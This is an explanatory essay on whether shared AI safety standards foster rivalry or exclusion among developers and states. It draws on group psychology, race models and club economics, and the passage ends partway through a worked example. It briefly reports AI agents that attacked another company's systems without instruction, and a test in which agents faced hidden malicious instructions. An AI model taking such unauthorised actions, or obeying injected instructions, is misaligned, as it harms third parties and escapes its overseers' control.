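# Do shared AI safety standards increase rivalry or exclusion between AI developers and between nations?

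## What a shared safety standard is, and when it becomes a moral one

AI safety standards are rules and commitments about how developers should build, test and release AI systems. Companies write them, alone or together, as do governments, groups of states and technical bodies. A *shared safety standard* is one that several developers or several states accept, whether or not it is legally binding. The usual argument for sharing standards is that a developer who expects its competitors to take the same precautions has less reason to skip them. But an agreement on what safe development requires also separates those who have accepted it from those who have not, and AI policy researchers disagree about how that affects relations between the two groups.

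How sharp the separation is depends a good deal on what the parties have agreed to. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten government bodies, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for independent evaluators on tests that software can grade. An evaluator first decides what the test is for, such as gauging how far people could misuse a model for cyberattacks. She then defines the capability to measure, checks that the questions measure it, and adjusts the prompts until the model performs near its best, since a badly prompted model can look less capable than it is. Anyone can follow these steps, and the network expects businesses and governments outside its membership to need evaluators who do.

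By contrast, the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) commits the founders of the partnership (GPAI), fourteen countries and the European Union, to supporting "responsible" AI in keeping with human rights and "our shared democratic values". The founders also said they looked forward to working with other interested countries. But a government that holds no free elections could not sincerely sign the commitment to democratic values, though it could carry out every step of the evaluation guide.

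The testing network has its own politics, though. The US member is a centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The centre takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). So a procedure's wording doesn't fully show how it will be used, and governments may disagree about whether it is a measurement method or a competitive move.

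### The kinds of standard

Company safety frameworks are the most local kind of safety standard, and one company's framework is not yet a shared standard. In a framework, a *frontier developer* (a company that builds the most capable general AI models) commits to test for certain dangerous capabilities and to apply certain safeguards if it finds them.

Companies take that further step when they make joint commitments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that 13 more developers agreed under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to publish their own frameworks by the French AI Action Summit.

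Government testing institutes test AI models and develop methods for testing them. Nine of the network's ten members, all but the United States, ran a joint trial on AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, considered the methods more important than the scores, but they still had to decide what counted as safe behaviour. An agent passed if it refused a harmful request. When an ordinary task contained a hidden malicious instruction, the agent had to ignore the instruction, and it failed if it refused the task outright.

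Summit and ministerial declarations state common aims and usually carry no penalty for failing to meet them. In GPAI's *New Delhi Declaration* (2024), for example, members recommitted to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and to the AI recommendation of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

Law adds a regulator and sanctions. The European Union's AI Act is the main example, and developers can use its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. The testing network's guide cites the Code's requirement that evaluations be valid and reproducible.

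Technical standards bodies publish methods that organisations adopt by choice, at least until a law or contract refers to them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of such methods, was open for public comment until March 2026. These bodies are not always neutral. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* includes the complaint that Chinese actors pushed standards favourable to themselves through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, but concludes that such misuse is the exception and that the most influential bodies still work well.

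### Different, exclusive, moralised

People often run together three properties of a standard that can occur separately.

A safety standard may simply *differ* between groups. Alongside the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, there are voluntary commitments that a think-tank under China's industry ministry released and several leading Chinese developers signed. Neither list has to shut anyone out. The problems caused by such differences are mostly practical. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), on cooperation between government testing institutes, describes companies that must satisfy conflicting expectations in different countries, and a danger that developers will move to wherever the rules are weakest.

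A standard may also *exclude*. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, a common security framework for AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the partners as the UK, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now use for AI on President Trump's orders.) All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative whose founding declaration dates from December 2025. An arrangement that gives its members benefits it denies to non-members is a *club*. Entry to a club is *values-gated* if only those who share stated political or moral values may join, as with GPAI, whose applicants must commit to the values in the OECD recommendation. Entry is *conduct-based*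 if anyone who meets stated, checkable requirements for behaviour may join. Companies can be excluded too. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a US government rulebook for frontier models that outsiders could not read, which annoyed smaller AI labs.

Finally, a standard may be *moralised*, which means that people treat a breach as wrongdoing and not only as a technical or commercial failing. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised four layers of checks, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes: internal controls on what models can do, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord is procedural and has no legal force, but Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution"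 crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding". That phrase shows how he wanted people to regard the accord. People's response when a signatory skips its audit will show whether they do, particularly whether they talk of a betrayal or of a gap in the controls.

A company can be outside an agreement without having been kept out of it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting on the accord but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. That does not prove that anyone excluded them.

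The word "responsible" does not make a standard moral by itself either. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls a system responsibly developed if most people would find its risks tolerable and the evidence about those risks acceptable. An engineer could fall short of that without being a bad person. GPAI's ministers came closer to a moral charge in their Tokyo statement, where they opposed the "illegal and irresponsible use" of AI (ActuIA, 2022), grouping irresponsibility with lawbreaking.

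Moralising a safety standard matters here because it may turn those who share it into a *morality-based group*, whose members are defined by shared beliefs about right and wrong. An *in-group* is the set of people, firms or states that count as "us", and the *out-group* is everyone else. Signing the same audit checklist need not create a morality-based group, but it might if the signatories come to think of themselves as the responsible developers. Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) how AI could acquire strong norms while fewer people felt like "outsiders" to the debate. Hagendorff went further in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) and argued that the AI race can turn into global cooperation only if people give up thinking in in-groups and out-groups. That argument is about how people frame AI development, and it leaves open whether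 any particular standard makes the framing worse.

### Exclusion, hostility, racing and rival institutions

"Rivalry" covers several outcomes, and a standard could produce one of them without the others.

Exclusion means that outsiders lose access to something members have, such as information, a vote or a supply of chips, and it can happen without ill will. *In-group favouritism* means helping one's own group more than others without harming the others. *Out-group hostility* means harming another group, or giving something up to keep it worse off. A company shows favouritism if it shares its safety research only with fellow signatories, and hostility if it gives up revenue just to keep a non-signatory from catching up. Motives are hard to identify in practice, since a state that restricts chip exports may want to hurt a rival, protect itself, or both.

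Racing is something else again. The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as developers or states competing to develop and deploy AI quickly for strategic or economic advantage, which raises the risk that they release unsafe systems. It can happen among parties who bear each other no grudge. Askell and colleagues show why with a simple game between two companies, each of which can be careful or careless. Let *p* be the probability that a company assigns to its rival being careful. Let *a* be the company's payoff if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless, and *d* if both are careless. Being careful is rational when

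*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

Suppose *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1. Caution is then worth 3*p* and carelessness 3*p* + 1, so the company cuts corners however much it trusts its rival. Both companies end up with 1 when they could have had 3, even though neither dislikes the other.

With the same numbers, moralising a standard could either encourage caution or discourage it. Askell and colleagues include praise and criticism among the incentives that might keep developers careful. If public criticism makes carelessness worth 2 points less to a company, being careful is the better choice at every value of *p*. But suppose the moral language also makes the company despise its rival, so that being careful and losing to that rival is worth −4 instead of 0. Being careful is then the better choice only if the company thinks its rival is more than 75 per cent likely to be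 careful too. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, whose model of an AI race Askell and colleagues draw on, call this sort of dislike *enmity*, meaning how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own.

The strength of the temptation to skip precautions depends on the payoffs. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), teams racing for a prize choose a SAFE or an UNSAFE action in each round. A team that ignores safety altogether can always reach the prize before careful teams do, but private interest conflicts with the group's interest only under some conditions. Companies can also agree on a common level of safety and keep to it while still competing to build the better product.

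The fourth outcome is rival institutions, where outsiders respond by setting up their own standards or bodies. Among states, this may accompany the formation of a *bloc*, a group that coordinates AI policy and that others see as one side of a contest. Separate institutions are not necessarily hostile, and they may even recognise each other's tests.

### Cause or accompaniment

If a group of states adopts a standard and its relations with an outsider then get worse, the standard may not be the cause. States that distrust one another seldom sign the same agreements, so the outsiders to almost any AI standard will include the signatories' existing rivals. Exclusion and hostility would therefore occur together even if the standard had no effect. A similar problem arises with companies. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) attributes pressure on safety to commercial competition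 among a handful of laboratories and, in addition, to US–China rivalry, both of which would exist without any shared standard.

Random assignment would settle whether a standard causes rivalry or exclusion. Experimenters can randomly assign people to groups and watch how they treat outsiders, but nobody can do that with governments, so the evidence for states and companies has to be less direct. Rivalry or exclusion should increase after the standard is introduced, and by more than the earlier trend would predict. Comparable outsiders who faced no such standard, or an open one, should not show the same change. It also helps if an outsider gives the standard as its reason for doing something that requires a real sacrifice, because complaining is easy. To attribute the effect to the moral part of a standard, one has to separate it from the material part, since a country that loses access to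 chips has a grievance whether or not anyone has called it irresponsible.

The San Francisco Declaration shows how hard this is. Asked the day after the signing whether it might affect the coming meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and the division of countries along ideological lines. The following week a Chinese state newspaper ran Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The declaration very probably caused both complaints, but it is much harder to show that it caused anything larger. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* describes how the U.S. and Chinese governments were already in dispute over rare earths and AI chips, with a tariff truce due to run out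 in January 2027. They were also preparing talks on how to warn each other of AI safety problems. If the emergency channel they had discussed in September never opens, it will be easy to blame the declaration, but VOA reported that the channel was not working even before the complaints began.

Another problem is that the declaration concerns theft, smuggling and "hostile actors", and sets no rules for building AI responsibly. So even if it were proven to have affected Chinese policy, that would be evidence about the effect of exclusion and would not show what effect moralising has.

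There are three competing views of what shared standards do. The first is that moral agreement among some developers or states turns the rest into enemies. The second is that a club with entry conditions makes AI safer, because outsiders have a reason to meet the conditions. The third is that rivalry comes first and rivals use standards to pursue it. These views differ on whether sharing morals causes hostility or only favouritism; whether hostility leads developers to take less care; whether outsiders join, stay away or build something of their own; and whether the standard or the rivalry came first.

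## The view that moral standards turn competitors into enemies

On the first view, safety standards turn competitors into enemies when people treat a breach as wrongdoing. In *The Psychology of Prejudice*, Brewer (1999) reviewed some forty years of research on how groups treat each other and concluded that once people regard their own rules as absolute, "moral superiority is incompatible with tolerance for difference", and contempt for outsiders replaces indifference. In *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025) argue that strong moral beliefs "can foster dogmatism, intolerance, and punitive actions". *The Ethics of AI Ethics* says that competitors in the AI industry already see one another "more or less as enemies".

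AI safety is likely to attract beliefs of this kind because the worst accidents could kill people. An engineer who thinks a rival's model could help someone build a biological weapon will see the rival's missing safeguards as a moral failing rather than a matter of preference. If her company has signed a safety standard and the rival hasn't, she can also easily use that difference to judge which company is careful. But Brewer and Decety and colleagues wrote about people in general, and Hagendorff about the AI race, so the argument depends on whether their ideas apply to companies and governments that share a safety standard.

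### How people come to favour their own group

Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, explains why people favour their own group even when they gain nothing by it. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) describes the steps in the theory. People sort themselves and others into groups. When belonging to a group matters to them, they think of themselves less as individuals and more as interchangeable members of it, which psychologists call depersonalisation. The group's reputation is then partly their own, so they want it to compare well with other groups. One way to achieve this is to rate and treat its members better than outsiders.

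Tajfel showed how little this takes. In his experiments, which Lumen Learning describes in a psychology textbook, boys divided points between other boys, believing that the points would help decide everyone's pay. They could give themselves none, and they knew the others only by code number and group. Everett and colleagues list three aims that participants pursue in such tasks: the largest total for everyone, the largest total for their own group, and the largest gap between the groups. Pursuing the largest gap can leave a participant's own group with fewer points. Suppose a boy can give 11 points to a member of his group and 12 to an outsider, or 9 to the member and 5 to the outsider. If he chooses the second option, he gives up two of his own side's points to put it four ahead.

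Favouritism doesn't require shared morals, since the boys' groups showed it without them. Signing the same safety standard might be enough to make the signatories' staff favour one another.

The theory also covers people whose group compares badly with another. They may try to leave their group, find a comparison that favors it, or compete to improve its standing. Their choice depends on whether they think they can move into the other group and whether they see the ranking as stable and legitimate. A developer whose competitors call it irresponsible could sign their standard, present itself as the champion of open models, or try to discredit the standard.

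Behavioural economists tend to prefer the explanation that people help their own group because they expect its members to help them back. The two explanations predict different behaviour towards an outsider that can show it returns favours. A company that shares safety findings with fellow signatories because it expects findings in return would also share them with that outsider, but one that shares out of pride in the group would not.

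### When favouritism becomes hostility

The sociologist William Graham Sumner wrote in 1906 that loyalty to one's own group and hatred of other groups grow together. Brewer thinks the two are separate. When she and Donald Campbell compared 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, they found almost no correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much social distance it kept from others. In her account, people restrict trust and help to their own group because helping requires some sacrifice and fellow members are more likely to return it. They can do this without wishing outsiders harm, but she names several conditions under which hostility follows.

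The most important condition in this view is moral superiority. As a group grows and its members no longer know each other personally, its customs acquire moral authority, and people who don't follow them start to look bad. Brewer thinks people usually avoid those they feel contempt for, so contempt doesn't lead directly to conflict. Some groups have despised each other for long periods without going to war. But when groups can no longer keep apart, the prospect of close contact or influence can turn contempt into hatred. AI developers can't easily keep apart, because they sell to many of the same customers and hire from the same small pool of researchers, and one company's accident could bring regulation on all of them.

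Perceived threat is another condition. Brewer cites a study in which Black South Africans who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes towards Afrikaners, but not towards English whites. The researchers attributed the difference to a perceived conflict with Afrikaners.

Her claim about common goals is less intuitive. A shared danger often brings people together within a group, but when groups distrust each other, needing the other side's cooperation reminds them of that distrust, and a common threat may lead them to blame one another. Two governments that both fear losing control of AI would each have to rely on the other's restraint, and they may be very unwilling to do so.

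Shared values, such as a common safety standard, might also increase rivalry among the companies that adopt them. If one company prides itself on careful testing and another on publishing its models openly, each can feel superior by its own measure. Once both adopt the same safety standard, they have a common measure, and they can't both come first.

Brewer adds that political leaders can exploit all of this by presenting outsiders as a threat in order to gain or keep power. She also expects more hostility where a single line divides everyone into two camps than where divisions cross, because people who are opponents in one respect are then colleagues in another. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* lists Baidu alongside Google and Amazon as members of the Partnership on AI, an industry association, in 2018. Shared memberships like this might soften a division between Chinese and American firms.

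### What moral conviction adds

People see their moral convictions as objectively true and applicable to everybody, according to *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (2021), a review by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues. Authorities and peers have comparatively little influence on these convictions. By contrast, people can feel strongly about other matters, such as which programming language to use, without thinking that anyone who disagrees is doing wrong.

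Research published in 2005 by Skitka and two colleagues found that people with stronger moral conviction about an issue wanted more social and physical distance from those who disagreed. In groups of people who disagreed and had to work together, stronger moral conviction was associated with less goodwill and less cooperation. According to *Introduction to Moral Conviction*, a set of reading notes on the research, these groups also found it harder to devise a procedure for resolving their disagreement. This is discouraging for AI governance, which depends heavily on procedures that people can accept while they still disagree.

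Convictions can also affect how people judge a procedure after seeing its result. In another of Skitka's studies, many people accepted a US Supreme Court ruling they disagreed with, but those with strong moral convictions did not. Skitka explained in Hidden Brain's *Moral Combat* that they thought the court fairer and more trustworthy if it had ruled their way, and less so if it had not. By analogy, a company convinced that a rival's model is dangerous may decide that any testing institute that clears the model must be incompetent or corrupt.

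The psychologists Napier and Tyler disputed Skitka's conclusions about fairness. Skitka and Mullen defended those conclusions in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* (2008), but granted that people's opinion of a procedure before the outcome sometimes predicts their opinion afterwards, even when they have a moral stake. So an institute that both companies trusted before the test might keep some of that trust.

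### Sherif's alternative

According to Muzafer Sherif's realistic conflict theory, people form groups because they need each other to reach a goal, and groups become hostile when they compete for something only one of them can have. If Sherif was right, moral agreement among some developers isn't enough to make enemies of the rest. Two companies with identical opinions about safety will become hostile if they compete for the same contracts, and neither will have much of a quarrel with a careless outsider whose success doesn't hurt it.

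The South African study fits this theory well. So does *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup*, which reports experiments with morality-based groups and concludes that a difference in moral beliefs does not by itself turn favouritism into hate. But Brewer goes further than Sherif. She accepts that clashes of interest matter and also thinks that moral superiority, distrust and rivalry over status can lead to conflict without such a clash.

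It's hard to tell whether morals or interests cause hostility by looking at frontier developers, because nearly every outsider is also a competitor. A more informative test would compare a university group that releases unsafe models but competes with nobody to a signatory that follows every rule but takes its fellow signatories' customers. If the other signatories denounced the university group and got on well with the competitor, that would suggest morals matter more than interests. Even this test wouldn't fully separate the two, because an accident at the university could cost the signatories money.

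### Four predictions about AI

Social identity theory predicts that parties to a safety standard will cooperate more with each other than with similar outsiders. They might share test results with one another first, or defend one another in public. Sherif would expect the same of companies with a common goal, as would economists who explain favouritism by expected returns. Such cooperation would therefore be weak evidence that moral standards create enemies, and the signatories could still be on good terms with everyone else.

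A more distinctive prediction from Brewer's condition of moral superiority is that *members will judge outsiders to be wicked and not merely behind*. Members would then watch a company they might otherwise have given time or advice, and they would see its improvements as public relations. The difference should show when an outsider that signatories have criticised publishes a decent safety framework. If signatories still assume the worst, they were objecting to more than the missing framework. Brewer cites research in which people gave outsiders less benefit of the doubt than they gave members of their own group.

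Skitka's work suggests that compromise will come to look like betrayal. Suppose one government offers another access to advanced chips in return for inspections of its data centres. Officials who see AI safety as a technical problem will ask whether the inspectors could detect cheating. Officials who see it as a matter of moral conviction may object to rewarding the other government at all, however good the inspections. Decety and colleagues likewise note that people resist exchanging moral values for money. On Sherif's theory, however, the two governments should be able to reach a deal if both would gain from it.

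Finally, *members will split over who is pure enough*. This prediction comes from research on the black sheep effect, in which people often judge and punish a deviant member of their own group more harshly than an outsider because the member endangers the group's reputation. Decety and colleagues report that the effect is strongest when people identify closely with the group or think its reputation is under threat. Signatories should then be angrier with a fellow signatory that skips an audit than with a company that never promised one. But that anger might have nothing to do with purity, since only the signatory has broken its word. Quarrels over matters the standard doesn't cover, such as whether a "responsible" company may accept military contracts, would be better evidence of a concern with purity.

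### Race rhetoric and its critics

Writers who apply such ideas to AI have mostly been concerned with talk of a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, drafted in November 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) noted that the language of a race was spreading and that it partly reflected real changes, such as China's announcement of ambitious goals for AI leadership. They distinguished the story of a race from an actual race and considered the dangers of both, including the temptation to cut corners on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict. A formal race model covers the temptation to cut corners in more detail.

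In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Hagendorff linked this argument to the psychology of groups. He observed that China, the United States and Europe constantly compare themselves with one another, and that the fear of falling behind had become a major motive for AI research. He warned that people devalue an out-group, stop seeing its members as individuals and, in the worst case, attack them for being "others".

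But he blamed the race for this, not ethical standards. He doubted that AI ethics guidelines had much effect, citing an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Seeing a professional code of ethics made no significant difference to their answers to ethical problems. A code with so little influence is unlikely to make anyone hate the people who reject it. The view that moral standards turn competitors into enemies is therefore more plausible where people already hold the convictions and the standard helps them recognise each other.

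Ó hÉigeartaigh has since sharpened his criticism of race rhetoric. In a 2025 essay, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he allowed that AI might at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). He objects to the story that the United States and China are already racing for such an advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a 2026 paper he co-wrote, argues that China's main AI plan concentrates on using AI throughout the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence.

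He also worries that telling this story could make it true. If American officials speed up because they think China is racing, Chinese officials gain a reason to race. Transformer illustrates how this might happen with a complaint from a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, who said the US government's new AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly concludes that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it.

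None of this shows that safety standards caused the hostility. In several of Transformer's examples, people cited the race as a reason to oppose safety rules. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Some companies also had money at stake. Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and its chief executive later told President Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win "the AI War". Brewer's point about leaders who exploit group divisions fits these cases better than her point about moral superiority, although some of the people involved were sincere, according to the article.

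The way worries about misuse came to centre on one country is somewhat better evidence for the moral view. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) describes how a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI, around 2021 and 2022, turned into a focus on China as an "authoritarian" actor. Broad American export controls followed in October 2022. The safety concern seems to have helped make China an enemy, but the two countries were already strategic rivals, and officials may have chosen the moral language to suit the policy. More recently, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard, which would make a standard set by China a threat however good its rules were.

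Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) consider the outsiders' side in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They borrow a distinction between "thin" moral principles, which people from any culture might accept, and "thick" ones, which make sense within a particular way of life. They argue that even a principle that sounds as thin as preventing AI from killing everyone causes controversy, because the real dispute is about how to spend money and effort now, and some people would rather spend them on caring for the sick or preventing dangerous concentrations of power.

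The people most worried about extinction also rely on long chains of hypothetical steps, which others distrust because wishful thinking can go unnoticed in them. Leibo and colleagues conclude that this community's values are thick after all and feel alien to people outside it. Outsiders may tolerate those values without wanting to make sacrifices for them. So a company could refuse a safety standard because it looks like another group's creed, and the signatories could take the refusal as proof that the company doesn't care whether people die.

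### Whether morality can protect outsiders

The best objection to the moral view is that a moral norm can oblige people to treat outsiders well. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* notes that ethical theory includes warnings against artificial divisions between in-groups and out-groups, and Decety and colleagues credit moral conviction with inspiring people to stand up against injustice despite the harm to themselves. A safety standard could require its signatories to warn any developer about a dangerous flaw and to hear outsiders out before condemning them. Signatories who held these duties as convictions might keep to them even when colleagues called them naive, because convictions resist peer pressure.

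Leibo and colleagues discuss an extreme example, a thought experiment that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. In it, religious fundamentalists are about to complete the first superintelligent AI when they imagine that an atheist had built it instead. They consider how they would persuade him not to impose his values on them, recognise that the same arguments apply to them, and decide not to impose theirs.

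Defenders of the moral view can reply that the people who apply a duty of fairness have often already judged the outsider. The people in Skitka's court study still cared about fairness, but they thought the court had been unfair because it reached what they saw as the wrong result. Signatories could likewise sincerely promise outsiders a fair hearing, then find fault with every hearing that cleared an outsider.

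Leibo and colleagues doubt Yudkowsky's example for a different reason. The example assumes that people who disagree about morals would agree if they understood each other better, but they think some disagreements are permanent and people need laws, courts and similar institutions to live with them. If they are right, it matters how much a duty to outsiders leaves to the signatories' judgement. Signatories have less room to decide which outsiders deserve help if they promise to report any dangerous flaw to the developer within 30 days than if they promise to treat outsiders fairly.

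## The view that a club with entry conditions makes AI safer

Supporters of the second view worry more about what outsiders gain by staying out of a safety agreement than about what its members think of them. A state or company that ignores a safety standard avoids the expense of complying but still benefits when others follow it, because accidents and attacks become rarer for everyone. Economists call this free riding. If free riders face no penalty, careful developers may lose customers to them and start to drop precautions too. Supporters therefore propose a club whose benefits go only to those who comply.

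Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gives a small example of the problem in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block output that could help someone make a biological weapon. For some models, the classifiers account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of answering users. Some competitors also run classifiers, but nothing obliges them to continue, and Amodei fears that companies will remove them to save money. A company that did so would keep the savings, but any resulting epidemic would also affect its competitors' customers.

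### Amodei's entente

Amodei made an international version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would get ahead in AI by securing its supply of chips, building quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment away from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy. Amodei hoped that as support spread, even the coalition's worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer and giving up the competition.

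According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, an article in the Journal of Political Risk, the new part of Amodei's plan was to offer autocracies the benefits of AI so that they would stop competing. But Amodei also hoped that AI would help dissidents in ways that dictators could not censor. An autocrat who reads Amodei's essay therefore learns that he could lose power by accepting the offer, which makes it much less attractive.

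By June 2026 the plan had become more like a club. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that democracies should keep increasing the rewards of joining their coalition and the disadvantages of staying out. Members would share chips freely, defend one another against hostile AI, and perhaps harmonise their rules for approving new drugs. In return, they would have to coordinate their policies on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks and reject AI-powered repression. Democracies would join first, and countries with less in common politically could follow if they met the coalition's standards. Entry would therefore depend on a country's values at first and more on its conduct later, although some of the required conduct is political.

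In September 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI had attacked another company's systems without being instructed to, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He wanted every frontier developer to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. This was a change of emphasis, since in January he had said he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except possibly on biological weapons.

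Amodei still supported restrictions on China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he opposed any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies, and backed limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he restated the international step as the United States coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls" (Amodei, 2026).

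The essays contain two different offers. Under the June offer, a country could obtain chips by meeting the coalition's standards. Under the November offer, the United States would seek China's cooperation on safety but withhold chips whatever China did. China might still cooperate because an accident would harm it too, but it couldn't gain chips by doing so. Amodei says he has no animus towards China and worries about it because it combines strong AI companies with an autocratic government and a surveillance state. If that is the reason for withholding chips, it would still apply even if China did well on safety tests.

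### Belfield's chip agreement and allied project

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, ties access to chips more closely to safety in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Under the scheme he describes, states that produce the most advanced AI chips would refuse to export them in large quantities to any state that an international agency had not certified as regulating frontier AI properly. They could reconsider once the state complied. States with their own safety rules would have a reason to take part, because a "compute haven", like a tax haven, would draw business away from them and might also build something dangerous. Governments could do the same at home by letting only companies that accept oversight accumulate enough chips for the largest training runs.

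Belfield also proposes a US-led partnership in which the American government, its allies and Western companies would train the most capable models together at closely guarded sites. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, which sorted partner countries into tiers that reflected how much they paid and affected how much technology they received. Expense is part of the reason for sharing, as he expected that the computing for a training run in 2030 could require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

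Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a purely national one, and ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and preventing misuse. He thinks a national project would be more secure and a private one more feasible. These are his own judgements, which he offers as a contribution to the debate. Some of them assume that a project with a clear lead has time to be careful, which other researchers dispute.

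The two proposals treat outsiders differently. A state can gain access to chips by regulating its developers, but that won't get it into the partnership, which is for US allies. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable. He also considers that, if the United States left its allies out, they could start their own project with Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He doubts they would get far, since the East Asian allies depend on American protection, but the possibility gives the allies some leverage over the partnership's terms.

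### Why voluntary coalitions shrink

Economists who study environmental treaties use a simple model to explain why agreements without penalties stay small. Suppose ten identical states each choose how much effort to put into safety. An effort of *e* lowers a state's own payoff by *e*²/2, and each unit of effort by any state raises every state's payoff by 1. A state acting alone chooses an effort of 1, because any more would lower its own payoff. A club of *k* states counts the gains to all its members, so each member makes an effort of *k*.

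If all ten states join, their efforts add up to 100. Each state gains 100 from that total and loses 50 through its own effort, which leaves it 50 better off. But a state can do better by leaving. The other nine then reduce their effort to 9 each and the leaver makes an effort of 1, for a total of 82. The leaver loses only 0.5 through its own effort, so it ends up with 81.5. States keep leaving for the same reason until three remain. A member of a club of three gets 11.5 and would get the same by leaving, so it has no reason to go. With no club at all, each state would get 9.5, so the club of three is hardly better than none.

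William Nordhaus, an economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, proposed a remedy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. He preferred this to a duty on the carbon emitted in making each product, because such duties are hard to calculate and would usually be too small to persuade a government to join. The tariff only has to make staying out more expensive than joining, even if it doesn't match the harm an outsider does to the climate.

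Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 countries and regions. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions were ones that cut emissions very little. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 per cent brought in all or nearly all of the regions. A price of $50 needed a tariff nearer 5 per cent, and at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff failed to bring in every region. A club that demands more of its members therefore needs stronger penalties. An AI club that asked only for audits and incident reports could manage with mild penalties, whereas one that limited how fast its members improved their models would need severe ones.

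Nordhaus's result relies on two assumptions that matter for AI. The first is that members of a climate club lose little or nothing by punishing outsiders, because standard trade theory implies that a small tariff can leave the country charging it slightly better off. The second is that outsiders would not retaliate, and he wanted trade law changed to forbid retaliation.

### One state's decision

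Suppose a state with a few large AI developers is deciding whether to adopt a safety standard. Each year, testing and delays would do it 10 units of harm, while its own precautions would bring it 3 units of benefit by making it safer. Other states' precautions also help it, but it gets that benefit whether or not it adopts the standard. Without a club, adopting the standard would leave it 7 units worse off each year, so it doesn't adopt it.

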